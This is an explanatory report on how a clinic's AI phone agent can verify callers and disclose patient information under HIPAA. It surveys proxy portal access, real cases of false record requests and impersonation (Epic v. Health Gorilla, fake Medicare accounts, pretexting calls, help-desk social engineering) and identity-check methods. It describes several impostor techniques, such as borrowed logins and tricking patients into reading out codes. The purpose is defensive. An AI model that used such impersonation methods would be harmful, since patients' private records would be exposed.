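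HHS wrote *A Health Care Provider's Guide to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* partly to stop providers from withholding information unnecessarily. In one example, a hospital discusses a patient's bill with her adult son when he phones about the charges. HHS also allows a health plan to help a daughter who calls about a claim for her hospitalized elderly mother. A receptionist who tells these callers that HIPAA forbids the conversation is wrong. However, HIPAA only permits these disclosures, so the hospital or plan can still decline and may prefer to wait until the patient can agree.

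This arrangement suits a human receptionist better than an AI agent. HIPAA doesn't require an identity check here because the rule relies on a person's judgment, and a receptionist can notice that a supposed son doesn't know which hip his mother broke. An agent that skips the check without such judgment will give the information to anyone who says "I'm her son." HHS's guidance on these calls doesn't address whether software can exercise professional judgment.

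A clinic might argue that its staff exercised judgment in advance when they wrote the agent's rules, such as "tell family members the time of an appointment." I think that argument may be weak in Ruth's case, because the regulation's test is whether a disclosure is in the individual's best interests, and a general rule does not reflect what Ruth told the front desk about her husband.

A patient's recorded agreement is a safer basis. If Ruth tells the clinic at check-in that Naomi may hear about appointments and bills, staff can record Naomi's name, her phone number and those two subjects. HHS does not require this note, but an agent has no other way to learn about the agreement.

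### Signed authorizations

A patient can also sign an authorization under section 164.508, which lets the clinic disclose records to anyone the form names. The form must describe the information, identify who may disclose it and who may receive it, state the purpose, and give an expiration date or event. It must also explain the right to revoke the authorization, whether the clinic can make treatment depend on signing, and the risk that the recipient will pass the information on. The patient must sign and date the form. If a personal representative signs instead, the form must describe their authority to act for the patient.

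An agent can check whether the clinic has an authorization form on file, whether the form has expired and whether it covers the requested records. The agent still needs to establish that the caller is the person named on the form, because the exemption for relatives doesn't apply to authorizations. It should send new or unusual forms to staff.

HHS's *Right to Access and Research* confirms that an authorization permits disclosure but does not require it. The clinic can therefore stop disclosing records under an authorization as soon as the patient phones to cancel it. HIPAA requires the revocation to be in writing, but the agent can have staff put a hold on the form that day.

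### What an agent can accept from any caller

An agent can take a message or a report of symptoms from any of the five callers below, provided it records who supplied the information. It should be more careful about making changes, because a new phone number could send the patient's future security codes to an impostor, and even saying "I've canceled that for you" confirms that the patient had an appointment.

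The agent also shouldn't promise caregivers secrecy. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* warns that a patient may learn through the shared record what a caregiver told a provider. For example, a son who reports that his mother has started drinking again should know that she may read what he said.

### A spouse

Ana Reyes calls the day before her husband's colonoscopy. She is driving him and wants to know when to arrive and when he has to stop eating. Marriage alone doesn't make her his personal representative, but she is involved in his care.

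If his chart lists Ana as someone who may hear about appointments, the agent can confirm it is speaking to her, then give her the time and instructions. It should leave out the findings from his last colonoscopy, which she doesn't need to drive him.

If the chart has no record of whether the caller may receive the patient's information, the agent can ask whether the patient can come to the phone. Once the agent has authenticated him, he can agree aloud to the disclosure. HHS describes a similar call, in which a patient comes on the line to confirm that a human resources employee is helping with a claim. The agent can also read the caller the clinic's standard colonoscopy instructions without confirming that the patient has an appointment.

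If the patient can't come to the phone, a staff member must decide whether to tell Ana the time. The agent should transfer the call at once because he has to stop eating that evening.

### An adult daughter with no papers

Carol Dunn's mother, Edith, is in the hospital with a broken hip. Carol calls Edith's clinic about an overdue bill and a follow-up visit. She has no power of attorney, and Edith never mentioned her to the clinic.

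The agent can record both questions, explain how the clinic handles disputed bills and tell Carol when to expect a reply. It shouldn't confirm that Edith owes anything or has a visit booked. A staff member can then decide whether answering is in Edith's best interests, and HHS's examples suggest it often will be. The answer should cover only the bill and the visit. HHS says a nurse may not tell a friend about an old medical problem unrelated to the patient's current condition, and the same limit applies to a daughter.

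If Carol wants a copy of the whole chart, she needs Edith's signature or legal authority of her own. Otherwise, staff should ask Edith as soon as she can answer and record what she says, so that the agent can help Carol next time. Refusing Carol wouldn't violate HIPAA, but if a clinic always refuses, she has a good reason to ask for Edith's password.

### The holder of a power of attorney not yet in force

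Paul Walsh's sister signed a health care power of attorney naming him. It takes effect only if doctors find that she can't make her own decisions, and she still can. Paul sends in the document and asks for her test results.

To be his sister's representative under HIPAA, Paul must already have authority under applicable law, and this document doesn't give it to him yet. HHS's chart of representatives lists "health care power of attorney" without discussing ones that take effect later, so an agent that relied on the document's title would wrongly treat him as her representative. The agent can accept the document and send it to staff. Until they have reviewed it, the agent should treat Paul as a brother who may be involved in his sister's care, and tell him only what she has agreed to.

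The answer could change if the power of attorney, as some do, gives its holder immediate access to health information and delays only the power to make decisions. Such a clause might work as a signed authorization if it contains everything that section 164.508 requires. The answer could also change if Paul's sister lost consciousness that morning. Someone would then have to find out what proof of incapacity the document requires and whether the clinic has it. Meanwhile, a clinician can tell Paul about her condition if that is in her best interests, just as HHS allows a surgeon to speak to the spouse of an unconscious patient.

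### The parent of a 15-year-old

A mother calls to ask whether her daughter came in last Tuesday and whether anyone prescribed birth control. She is probably her daughter's personal representative for most purposes, so the agent must verify her identity and authority. It can then tell her about ordinary care, such as a vaccination or a follow-up for a broken wrist.

Whether a mother may hear about her daughter's birth control depends on state law, who consented to the care, whether the daughter wanted her involved, and any promise of confidentiality the mother made. An agent can't work this out during a call, so a clinician has to mark the visit as confidential beforehand or decide afterward whether the mother may be told.

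Refusing can also disclose something. If the agent says "I can't discuss that visit," the mother learns that there was one, and "I see no visit on Tuesday" may be a lie. The agent needs to give all parents of teenagers the same answer, whether or not the chart contains anything confidential. It could say that the list it reads from may not include every visit and that staff handle questions about certain kinds of care. Those staff have to reply promptly, because making every parent of a teenager wait weeks for a review of the whole record would create the kind of obstacle that OCR warns against in its letter.

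### An estranged partner who knows every identifier

Daniel Adler knows Ruth's date of birth, ZIP code and Social Security number, and who her doctor is. If he gives his real name, these details don't help him, because Ruth has told the clinic not to speak to him. In a similar HHS example, a woman has asked that her family not be told about her illness, so her nurse can't talk to her brother about it.

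Patients can also formally ask a clinic to restrict disclosures to relatives. According to Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the clinic generally doesn't have to agree. But Ruth's objection would still stand if the clinic refused such a request, and the clinic would have difficulty justifying a disclosure to Daniel as something she accepts or as being in her best interests.

The agent can take a message from Daniel, but it should not confirm that Ruth is a patient, and it should use the same words it uses for any caller without recorded permission. Saying "You've been removed from her contacts" would tell him what she did, which could put her in danger. These protections work only if staff recorded her objection where the agent checks. If the chart still lists Daniel as her husband and emergency contact, the agent may mistake him for an approved caregiver.

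If Daniel produces an old power of attorney, a person, not the AI agent, must decide whether to give him access, because the clinic has to establish whether the document is still valid and whether the abuse exception applies. If he has a friend call and pretend to be Ruth, the rules about authority won't help, because the agent will treat the caller as the patient. Only a stronger identity check can stop the call.

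### How few caregivers have their own access

Most patient portals can give a caregiver a separate login to the patient's record, called proxy access or shared access. This resolves many of the questions above, since the patient has named the caregiver and the caregiver signs in as themselves, but few people use it. *Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations*, a review of earlier research, found six studies that counted registered caregivers for adult patients. In all six, fewer than 3% of portal accounts had a registered caregiver.

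Registered caregivers are more common where patients are older and sicker. Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues (2025), in *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults’ Patient Portals*, studied 16,005 patients aged 65 or over at three US health systems. About 10% had a registered caregiver. The share was 25% at a geriatric medicine service and 20% at a cancer service for older adults, but 5% at a group of primary care clinics.

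The three systems spent a year trying to raise these numbers with brochures, posters and reminders from staff, without success. Among patients without a registered caregiver, 0.7% added one in the six months before the campaign and 0.6% did in the six months after it. Among caregivers who already had access, average monthly logins rose from 5.9 to 6.8, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the campaign was the cause.

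### How many use the patient's login

Gleason and colleagues also surveyed patients and caregivers through the portal. Of the 91 caregivers who answered, 48 said they logged in as the patient, 31 used their own login and 12 did both, so about two-thirds used the patient's login at least some of the time. The share could be quite different elsewhere, because this was a small group of volunteers and only 15% of the people invited responded.

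The evidence on teenagers is stronger because it comes from portal messages rather than self-reports. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* (Ip, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 25,642 messages from 3,429 accounts of patients aged 13 to 18 at three children's hospitals. Software flagged an account for guardian access if a message referred to the patient in the third person, used a phrase such as "my son" or was signed with a guardian's name. Physicians then read the messages from 200 accounts at each hospital to measure how often the software was wrong.

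After correcting for those errors, Ip and colleagues estimated that guardians had used 64%, 70% and 76% of the accounts at the three hospitals. Between 0.3% and 10% of patients had a registered proxy account. Guardian use was less common among older teenagers, but the software still flagged it in 40% to 50% of 17-year-olds' accounts.

These percentages cover only the 38% of teenagers' accounts that had sent a message. Ip and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, since a parent can read a record without writing anything. But parents may write most of the messages, in which case accounts with messages would show more guardian use than the rest. Even if no guardian had ever opened an account without messages, the estimates would still imply that guardians used about a quarter of all the teenagers' accounts.

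### Why caregivers borrow passwords

Many families don't know that shared access exists. Only 43% of the patients who answered Gleason and colleagues' survey had heard of it. Ip and colleagues suggest that staff sometimes give a parent the child's account by mistake, and that many people don't recognize the word "proxy". Some teenagers share their passwords willingly, and some parents pressure their children for access or get it secretly. Ip and colleagues couldn't tell from the messages which explanation was most common.

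Registration can also be an obstacle. *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* describes processes so limited or burdensome that willing patients and caregivers work around them. In *Users’ perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access to older adults’* portals, a health IT specialist said that caregivers are not allowed to use their own charts to send messages about somebody else. Under that rule, a daughter who is a patient at the same clinic can't write about her mother from her own account, but she can log in as her mother with a shared password and no paperwork.

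Blocking every shared login would hurt people who depend on help. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that caregivers more often manage the accounts of older adults, men, non-white patients, people who don't speak English, noncitizens and people with public insurance. In Gleason and colleagues' survey, about a fifth of the caregivers were helping a patient who didn't speak English.

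### What a borrowed login does to an agent

A successful login shows only that the user has the password. If Edith Dunn's daughter Carol logs in with Edith's password, an agent that treats the login as proof of identity will greet her as Edith and tell her everything it would tell Edith. If Carol used her own proxy account, the agent could at least identify her as Carol.

The chart also becomes less accurate. If Carol says there has been no pain this week, the agent records that the patient reports no pain. Gleason and colleagues warn of confusion and mistakes when clinicians don't know who is writing to them. They also note that patients complete legal documents through portals.

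A shared password is also hard to revoke. Ruth can have Daniel removed from her list of contacts, but if he learned her portal password years ago, it will work until she changes it. Separate accounts make it possible to remove one person's access, but they don't fully prevent abuse. Staff in the *Users' perspectives* study thought separate accounts might stop abusers from logging in as the patient, but worried that an abuser with registered access could keep using it.

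A second identity check can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose a mother set up her 15-year-old daughter's account with her own cell phone number. When she logs in as her daughter, the agent sends a code to the number on file, and the mother receives it. The agent now has two pieces of evidence that it is talking to the daughter, and it may read out details of a visit the daughter was entitled to keep private. Ip and colleagues recommend that dedicated staff make sure at sign-up that the contact details belong to the teenager.

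An agent can also ask who is using it. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, based on interviews with 10 older, low-income adults, discusses a portal that does this after each login. When a caregiver identifies themselves, the portal suggests setting up a proxy account and sends the patient a message about it. The paper acknowledges that this might look like approval of password sharing.

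A voice agent could ask, "Am I speaking with Edith, or with someone helping her?" and listen for phrases such as "my mother", much as Ip and colleagues' software did. That software missed 19% to 28% of the accounts in which physicians found a guardian, so listening alone would let many caregivers pass as patients. The question works better with people like Carol, who have no reason to hide, but Daniel's friend will say that she is Ruth.

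## How have people obtained medical records with false requests?

In the largest recent case of false requests, companies allegedly obtained records by falsely claiming to treat the patients. Other impostors have opened online accounts in patients' names, phoned pretending to be relatives, or convinced a hospital's help desk that they worked there. Few known cases resemble the example of Daniel Adler's friend phoning the clinic as Ruth. Researchers in Europe have also sent false requests to see how many organizations would answer.

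### False claims of treatment

A hospital treating someone who fell ill far from home can request their records electronically from other hospitals. Two national frameworks, Carequality and the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), set the rules for these exchanges. According to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026), private organizations created Carequality and Congress created TEFCA.

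The requester's software sends details such as the patient's name and date of birth, along with the purpose of the request. If the stated purpose is treatment, HIPAA allows the hospital holding the records to release them without the patient's signature, and the frameworks generally require the hospital to respond. The hospital's software looks for a matching chart and returns the documents, usually without any employee reading the request.

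Firms called implementers connect clinics and other customers to record-sharing frameworks and must make sure that these customers will use the records properly. The hospital therefore depends on the implementer's earlier check. A sham clinic that passes this check can request thousands of charts, and each request looks like one from a real clinic.

In January 2026 Epic, which sells record systems and is also an implementer, sued the competing implementer Health Gorilla and several of its customers. Three health systems (Trinity Health, UMass Memorial Health Care and Reid Health) and OCHIN, a health technology provider, joined Epic as plaintiffs.

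According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla's customers posed as providers, obtained nearly 300,000 patient records and marketed them to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. To appear genuine, the customers allegedly used shell companies, fictitious websites and fake National Provider Identifiers, the numbers the government assigns to health care providers. When caught, they allegedly formed new companies and carried on. The plaintiffs say Health Gorilla let these customers in knowingly or despite clear warning signs. The nearly 300,000 records came only from organizations that use Epic. Epic (2026) alleges that the companies also took an unknown number from other organizations, including the Department of Veterans Affairs.

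The complaint alleges that RavillaMed, which offers care for chronic conditions, obtained more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, but sent far fewer back. Epic argues that a company treating that many patients would produce records of its own. The imbalance is a good reason to ask questions, though a new practice might also request more records than it sends for a while. The plaintiffs also allege that some companies hid such imbalances by adding clinically useless documents to the networks. If so, an automatic check that only counted documents would miss those companies.

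Health Gorilla denies the allegations and says it suspended the connections and began investigating as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Epic had built the suit on facts that Health Gorilla volunteered. The company said this was a governance dispute that belonged in the frameworks' own contractual process, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. It also accuses Epic of using the courts to deter competitors. RavillaMed and another defendant, LlamaLab, filed a separate motion to dismiss, according to Keeler's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* (2026). The plaintiffs opposed dismissal in March.

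### What one defendant admitted

GuardDog Telehealth, a Health Gorilla customer, settled in March 2026 by agreeing to a judgment against it. It stated there that it had meant to provide chronic care and remote monitoring, but this "did not happen". Instead, it had requested medical records, summarized them and given them to law firms. Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* adds that GuardDog got the records "by asserting a treatment purpose". The judgment permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through either framework and requires it to delete what it obtained. According to Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026), the judgment does not affect the claims against the other defendants.

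GuardDog also said in the judgment that it had believed the practice was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew about it. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog had never told it of any use other than treatment, and cited 21 recorded meetings. The two companies then issued a joint press release in which a co-owner of GuardDog said that its services were for treatment and that the patients had signed HIPAA authorizations. The claim about treatment is hard to reconcile with the judgment, in which GuardDog agreed that the care never took place.

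Signed authorizations would not have justified the requests either, because a clinic can read an authorization before responding and may refuse. GuardDog labeled its requests as treatment, so it got automatic answers and avoided that review.

GuardDog requested records under its own name, and no one disputes that hospitals matched the patients to the right charts. But the company had no authority to obtain those charts because it wasn't treating the patients, and no hospital could see that it wasn't.

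### Requests under another company's name

The case may also involve another false identity. GuardDog, a defendant, claims that another defendant, a data broker called Unit 387, requested records under the name of GuardDog's predecessor without its knowledge, Healthcare Dive reports. GuardDog said it did not learn the full extent of these requests until 2025. No court has tested GuardDog's account.

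Someone took more than 100,000 records, about a third of the total in the lawsuit, using the Carequality directory entry of SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions. SelfRx's founder swore in a declaration, which Epic quotes, that the company had requested records for "only 21 patients" and that he did not know who took the rest. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that Epic had since dropped its claims against the company. If the declaration is accurate, the hospitals' logs list SelfRx for requests it did not make, and no one can tell from the logs alone who made them.

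### Where the case stands

No court has ruled on whether the main allegations are true. The latest ruling is a procedural order of August 7, 2026, in which the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation brought nine class actions by patients before one federal judge in southern Florida. The panel also intends to add Epic's own lawsuit, subject to any objections. The order describes Health Gorilla's conduct as having "led to all the alleged breaches", but the panel was deciding where to hear the cases and did not rule on liability. It listed as open questions whether the customers misused the frameworks and whether and when Health Gorilla knew. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists Epic's suit as pending.

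Some of the patients are also suing Epic and health systems that released records, including Trinity Health, for failing to protect them. A hospital can therefore be suing the companies that allegedly deceived it while its own patients sue it.

### The earlier dispute over Integritort

Epic had made a similar accusation in 2024 against customers of Particle Health, another company that connects organizations to Carequality. It filed a formal dispute with Carequality and alleged that one customer, Integritort, was requesting records under the pretense of treatment to find potential participants in class action lawsuits.

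Particle sued Epic that September, claiming Epic was using its dominance in medical records to shut out a competitor. A year later, a federal judge dismissed some of Particle's claims but let its monopolization claims proceed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*. An Epic spokesperson pointed out that the judge had also called the corrective action plan that Carequality imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable". The ruling decided which of Particle's claims could proceed, so it did not settle what Integritort did with the records.

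Health Gorilla and Particle both accuse Epic of using privacy concerns against its rivals. Epic has a commercial interest in these disputes, but that doesn't make its accusations false, and the GuardDog judgment supports at least part of the later accusation.

A clinic's phone agent can receive the same kind of false request on a smaller scale. Suppose a caller says she works for a cardiologist who is seeing Ruth Adler tomorrow and needs her latest scan. Even if the caller does work for the cardiologist, Ruth may never have made an appointment. HIPAA doesn't require the clinic to answer, so the agent can pass the request to staff, who can ask Ruth or call the cardiologist's main number.

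### Accounts opened in the patient's name

The clearest US case of large-scale patient impersonation involved Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 or disabled. On May 2, 2025, its call center began hearing from people who had received letters confirming Medicare.gov accounts they hadn't opened. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, investigated and found that unknown people had been creating such accounts since 2023.

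Impostors created Medicare accounts in other people's names by supplying each person's correct last name, date of birth, ZIP code, Medicare number and coverage start date. About 103,000 people may have been affected, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS says 100K impacted in 'data incident' involving suspicious Medicare accounts*. CMS said the information came from unknown external sources. It deactivated the accounts and mailed people new cards with new numbers.

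The impostors gave five correct facts, more than the two identifiers that vendors often treat as a legal standard. Three of the five (the name, the Medicare number and the coverage start date) are printed on the Medicare card, which patients routinely hand to receptionists. A clinic's billing file probably contains most or all of the five, so a single theft could let someone impersonate thousands of the clinic's patients elsewhere.

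The facts led to the right person's Medicare record, so the record match worked, but identity proofing failed because Medicare accepted those same facts as proof of who was opening the account. Anyone who later signed in with the password would then have passed authentication. CMS warned that whoever created an account could have seen the person's diagnosis codes, providers and dates of service.

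The confirmation letters exposed the fraud because Medicare mailed them to the beneficiaries, but the oldest accounts had existed for at least 16 months before the calls began. A letter also alerts the patient only if the address is current and nobody else opens the mail. Ruth has moved since her last clinic visit, so a letter about a new portal account might go to the house she used to share with Daniel.

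### Callers posing as the patient or a relative

Obtaining someone's health information in violation of HIPAA is a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of 10 years if the offender meant to sell it, profit from it or cause harm. Many of the known prosecutions concern employees who misused legitimate access to records, and few appear to concern people who phoned a clinic and pretended to be a patient.

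In December 2007 federal prosecutors in Seattle charged a group of private investigators with using false pretenses to obtain confidential tax, employment and medical information. A similar British case against the detective agency ICU Investigations ended in convictions in 2013. The agency's staff had tricked doctors' offices, utility companies and others into revealing personal details. The agency mostly traced debtors, so it probably wanted addresses from doctors' offices more than diagnoses. Such callers could have gotten what they needed from a clinic that guarded test results closely but read out patients' addresses to "confirm" them.

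Two other foreign cases involved people posing as relatives. In one, in December 2012, two Australian radio presenters phoned King Edward VII's Hospital in London, where the Duchess of Cambridge was a patient, and pretended to be Queen Elizabeth and Prince Charles. One nurse put the call through to another, who described the duchess's condition. Nobody had checked who was calling. HIPAA would not have required a check, because it has an exemption for relatives involved in a patient's care.

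The other case involved a German telecommunications company, 1&1, but a clinic's call center could easily make the same mistake. A customer's former partner phoned, said she was his wife, and gave his name and date of birth. The company told her his new phone number, which she used to harass him. The German privacy regulator fined 1&1 €9.55 million in 2019. A court in Bonn reduced the fine to €900,000 the next year but agreed that the company's check had been inadequate.

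1&1's call center failed to properly verify either the caller's identity or her authority. It accepted two facts about the customer as proof of who she was, then gave her his number because she claimed to be his wife. The customer had changed his number, much as Ruth has moved and told the clinic not to speak to Daniel. People who take such steps are often trying to avoid someone who knows their personal details.

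### Callers posing as employees

Impostors have also phoned hospital help desks and posed as employees, often from finance departments. The Health Sector Cybersecurity Coordination Center, then a unit of HHS, warned of these calls in *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024). The callers gave correct identifying details, including the last four digits of the employee's Social Security number, and persuaded staff to register a new phone for the employee's login codes.

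These callers mainly wanted money, and once logged in, they tried to redirect insurers' payments to their own bank accounts. But an employee's login may also give access to patient records, and someone who takes over a clinician's account could read far more charts than someone who impersonates one patient.

The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also described this method in a joint warning, first published in 2023, about Scattered Spider, a criminal group that has attacked many industries. Its members pose as employees to get help desks to reset passwords and move login codes to devices the group controls.

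Aflac, a supplemental health insurer, announced in June 2025 that intruders had entered its US network through social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than software. It later notified about 22.65 million people that files containing their information, including health and claims data for some, might have been affected. Aflac did not say in its announcement whom the intruders had deceived, so the attack may not have involved a help desk.

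In the help-desk cases, the hospital failed to verify the caller's identity. The caller named a real employee who was entitled to use the account. Requiring a second login code did not help, because the caller asked the help desk to send the code to a different phone.

A patient phone line that resets portal passwords or updates phone numbers has the same weakness, so those changes should require an identity check at least as strong as the one for reading out a test result.

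### Experiments with false access requests

These cases can't show how often false requests succeed, because nobody knows how many failed. Researchers in Europe have tried to measure the success rate using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right to copies of their personal data from almost any organization, normally within a month.

For *GDPArrrrr: Using Privacy Laws to Steal Identities* (2019), James Pavur wrote to about 150 organizations in the name of his fiancée and co-author, Casey Knerr, with her consent, and requested her personal data. He started with little more than her name, email addresses and phone numbers, and used some of what the first organizations revealed to make later requests more convincing.

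Of the 150, 83 were known to hold data about Knerr:

- 24% released it without properly verifying who was asking
- 16% asked for a kind of evidence that would have been easy to forge, which Pavur did not supply
- 39% asked for strong identification
- the rest ignored the request, said they had no data or deleted her account

The 24% amounts to about 20 organizations, which together released her Social Security number, her mother's maiden name and her school grades. The first two are common answers to security questions, so one organization's mistake made it easier to deceive the next. The 16% might also have released data to someone willing to forge a document. According to Pavur, very large companies generally did well and small ones tended to ignore him. Mid-sized businesses that knew about the law but had no specialized process for requests did worst.

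For *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR 'Right of Access'* (2019), Mariano Di Martino and colleagues obtained full access to someone else's data from 15 of 55 organizations (27%). The organizations included banks, shops and entertainment companies. Unlike Pavur, Di Martino and colleagues used forged material as well as publicly available information. The data they received included financial transactions and a history of a person's movements.

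A third experiment from the same year, *GDPiRated* (Matteo Cagnazzo, Thorsten Holz and Norbert Pohlmann, 2019), found that organizations were worse at verifying the sender of a paper letter than the sender of an electronic request. A clinic that improves its phone and portal checks should therefore also review how it verifies requests sent by mail.

Di Martino and a partly different team returned to 40 organizations after giving them two years to fix the problems. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (2022) reports that 53% of the previously vulnerable organizations had not fixed their procedures, and that 27% of those that had passed the first time appeared to have become weaker. These percentages are rough because each group was small, but they suggest that telling an organization about a weakness often isn't enough to get it fixed, and that a clinic should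 repeat its tests.

### What the experiments can tell a US clinic

The two 2019 success rates, 24% and 27%, don't predict how often a US clinic would accept a false request. Most of the organizations were not health care providers, and many knew their customers only through an online account. A clinic has usually met the patient and may have a copy of their driver's license. HIPAA also requires clinics to verify identity, whereas the GDPR lets an organization ask for more proof when it has reasonable doubts. The results also don't show how an AI agent would respond on the phone, because the researchers mostly wrote to employees.

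The organizations face pressures similar to a clinic's. Both laws set a deadline, punish organizations that wrongly deny access and let them choose how to check identity. An employee who receives a confident letter citing the law may worry more about refusing a real customer than about answering an impostor. HIPAA's shorter deadline, which applies to clinics from July 2027, could increase that worry.

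A US clinic could run a similar test on itself with volunteers who let colleagues request their records. The test would need to include honest callers as well as impostors, because an agent that rejected everyone would score perfectly on false requests.

### Why nobody knows how many records impostors obtain

No public source counts the medical records that US clinics have released to people posing as patients. HHS publishes a list of breaches that affect 500 or more people, sorted into categories such as hacking, theft and unauthorized disclosure. The list has no category for impersonation, and a case in which someone impersonates one patient would be too small to appear on it, since the impersonator usually obtains only one record.

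Organizations also report smaller breaches to HHS, which publishes only totals for them. For 2022, it received almost 64,000 such reports covering about 257,000 people, or roughly four per report. Some of these breaches may involve impostors, but the totals don't show how many. The totals also exclude any false request that the organization never discovered.

A clinic is unlikely to discover a false request by itself. If Daniel's friend passes the check as Ruth, the clinic's log will show that Ruth called, answered the questions correctly and received her appointment time. Ruth won't know about the call. She might become suspicious if Daniel turned up at the cancer clinic on Thursday, but she could just as easily think a relative had told him about the appointment.

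The known cases were discovered in ways that would seldom help Ruth. Epic could look for unusual patterns across tens of thousands of requests. Medicare mailed letters to the people whose names the impostors had used. The London hospital's callers broadcast their hoax, and researchers published their false requests. An estranged husband who wants one appointment time doesn't make an unusual number of requests or take any money, and he has good reason to keep quiet.

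The public record therefore probably overstates the share of false requests that involve organized fraud and understates the share made by relatives and former partners, though the size of the error is unknown. A clinic that has received no complaints also cannot conclude that its identity check works, because most people harmed by an impostor would not know to complain.

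## How well do the available identity checks work?

A clinic can check a caller's identity with questions, a one-time code, a return call, a portal login, an identity document with a live photo, or a comparison of the caller's voice with an earlier recording. None of these keeps out nearly all impostors while letting in nearly all patients. Most patients can answer the questions that phone agents usually start with, but so can anyone who has the patient's details. Document checks should be harder to fool, but the best product in a US government test rejected about one in ten genuine people.

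### NIST's levels of proofing and authentication

The main US benchmark is SP 800-63-4, the 2025 edition of NIST's digital identity guidelines. It sets separate levels, from 1 to 3, for identity proofing and authentication.

| Level | Proofing | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of evidence, with the person's details checked against reliable records | One factor, such as a password or a texted code |
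| 2 | Stronger evidence, such as a driver's license plus a phone account, and stricter tests that it belongs to the applicant | Two factors, such as a password and a code, with a phishing-resistant option available |
| 3 | A supervised session on site, where trained staff also collect a biometric such as a face image or fingerprint | Two factors, one of them a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off the device |

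An account needs both grades. If a patient opens a portal account with level 2 proofing but protects it with only a password, anyone who learns the password gets in.

Identity proofing has three steps. The organization works out which person the applicant claims to be, checks that the evidence is genuine, and confirms that it belongs to the applicant. A phone agent that asks for a birth date and ZIP code does only the first step, which is close to a record match.

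According to NIST, federal agencies must use at least level 2 authentication when they put personal information online, but following its guidelines is voluntary for other organizations, including private clinics. However, HHS expects providers to follow current best practices when they verify requesters, so a clinic that relies on a method NIST has ruled out should write down why.

Some health data exchanges require level 2. TEFCA, the national record-sharing framework, lets patients request their own records through an app, but the app's operator must first verify the patient's identity at level 2. The federal Health Technology Ecosystem, a voluntary program that CMS launched in 2025, also calls for level 2 identity proofing and authentication when patients use participating apps and networks. Neither covers an ordinary call to a clinic's phone agent.

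NIST wrote the levels for online accounts, and they don't fit phone calls well. Even level 1 requires login details to travel over an encrypted connection to a verified recipient. Reading a password aloud over an ordinary phone line probably doesn't meet that standard, even if the password is strong.

### Knowledge-based questions

In knowledge-based verification, the agent compares the caller's answers with facts on file, such as a date of birth, ZIP code or member number. Some services instead ask multiple-choice questions based on credit records, such as which of four streets the caller once lived on. NIST forbids knowledge-based verification in identity proofing and says that knowing a Social Security number is not evidence of identity. Organizations may still use such questions as one signal in a fraud-detection program.

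Large breaches have made birth dates and member numbers much less secret. In 2015 the insurer Anthem disclosed that intruders had taken data on nearly 79 million people, including both of these facts. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, affected about 193 million people, more than half the US population, and the stolen data included both facts for many of them. Not every impostor has these files, but a clinic can't assume that a stranger doesn't know a patient's birth date. Insurers can replace member numbers, as Medicare did after impostors opened false accounts, but they can't replace birth dates.

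Relatives and former partners never needed a stolen file. Daniel Adler can answer almost anything a clinic might ask about Ruth.

Honest callers fail identity checks when the chart is wrong or out of date. Ruth has moved, so her correct ZIP code doesn't match her chart. Other patients fail because they changed their names, because a clerk mistyped their birth date, or because dementia keeps them from remembering the answers.

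Questions suit a phone call because the caller needs no device and no preparation. They also remain useful for finding the right chart.

### A code sent to the number on file

The agent sends at least six random digits by text or automated call to the phone number in the chart, and the caller reads them back. This works well during a call, since most people can read a text while they talk. An automated call can reach a landline, unless the caller is already using it.

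NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classifies login codes sent over the phone network as restricted, the only method with that status. An organization that uses them must assess the risks, warn users and offer at least one unrestricted alternative. Each code must expire within 10 minutes and work only once. NIST does not allow login codes to be sent by email.

A criminal may persuade a phone company to move the patient's number to another SIM card, which then receives any verification codes sent to that number. NIST therefore advises checking for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending a code.

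An impostor can also get the code from the patient. Suppose Daniel's friend phones the clinic pretending to be Ruth, and the agent texts a code to the real Ruth. The friend then calls Ruth, claims to be from the clinic and asks her to read out the code. NIST does not consider these codes phishing-resistant, because nothing ties a code to the call that prompted it. Adding "Share this code only if you called us" to the text would help a little.

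Families often share phones, and NIST advises organizations to let several people register the same one. A couple who share a phone can then both use codes sent to it, but each can also pass as the other. Even with separate phones, a husband may be able to read his wife's code on her locked screen.

The check locks out patients who have changed their number, lost their phone or live without mobile coverage. Letting them update the number after answering a few questions would undo the protection. NIST treats a new number as a new login device, which requires its own safeguards.

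Adding a birth date to the code doesn't bring the check up to level 2 either, because at that level the code has to accompany a password or a biometric comparison.

### Calling the patient back

In a callback, the clinic ends the call and dials a number it already has for the patient. This defeats callers who fake their caller ID, because the clinic chooses the number it dials. If Daniel's friend calls pretending to be Ruth, the real Ruth answers the callback and learns that someone has been asking about her. The friend also can't coax a code out of her, because a callback doesn't use one.

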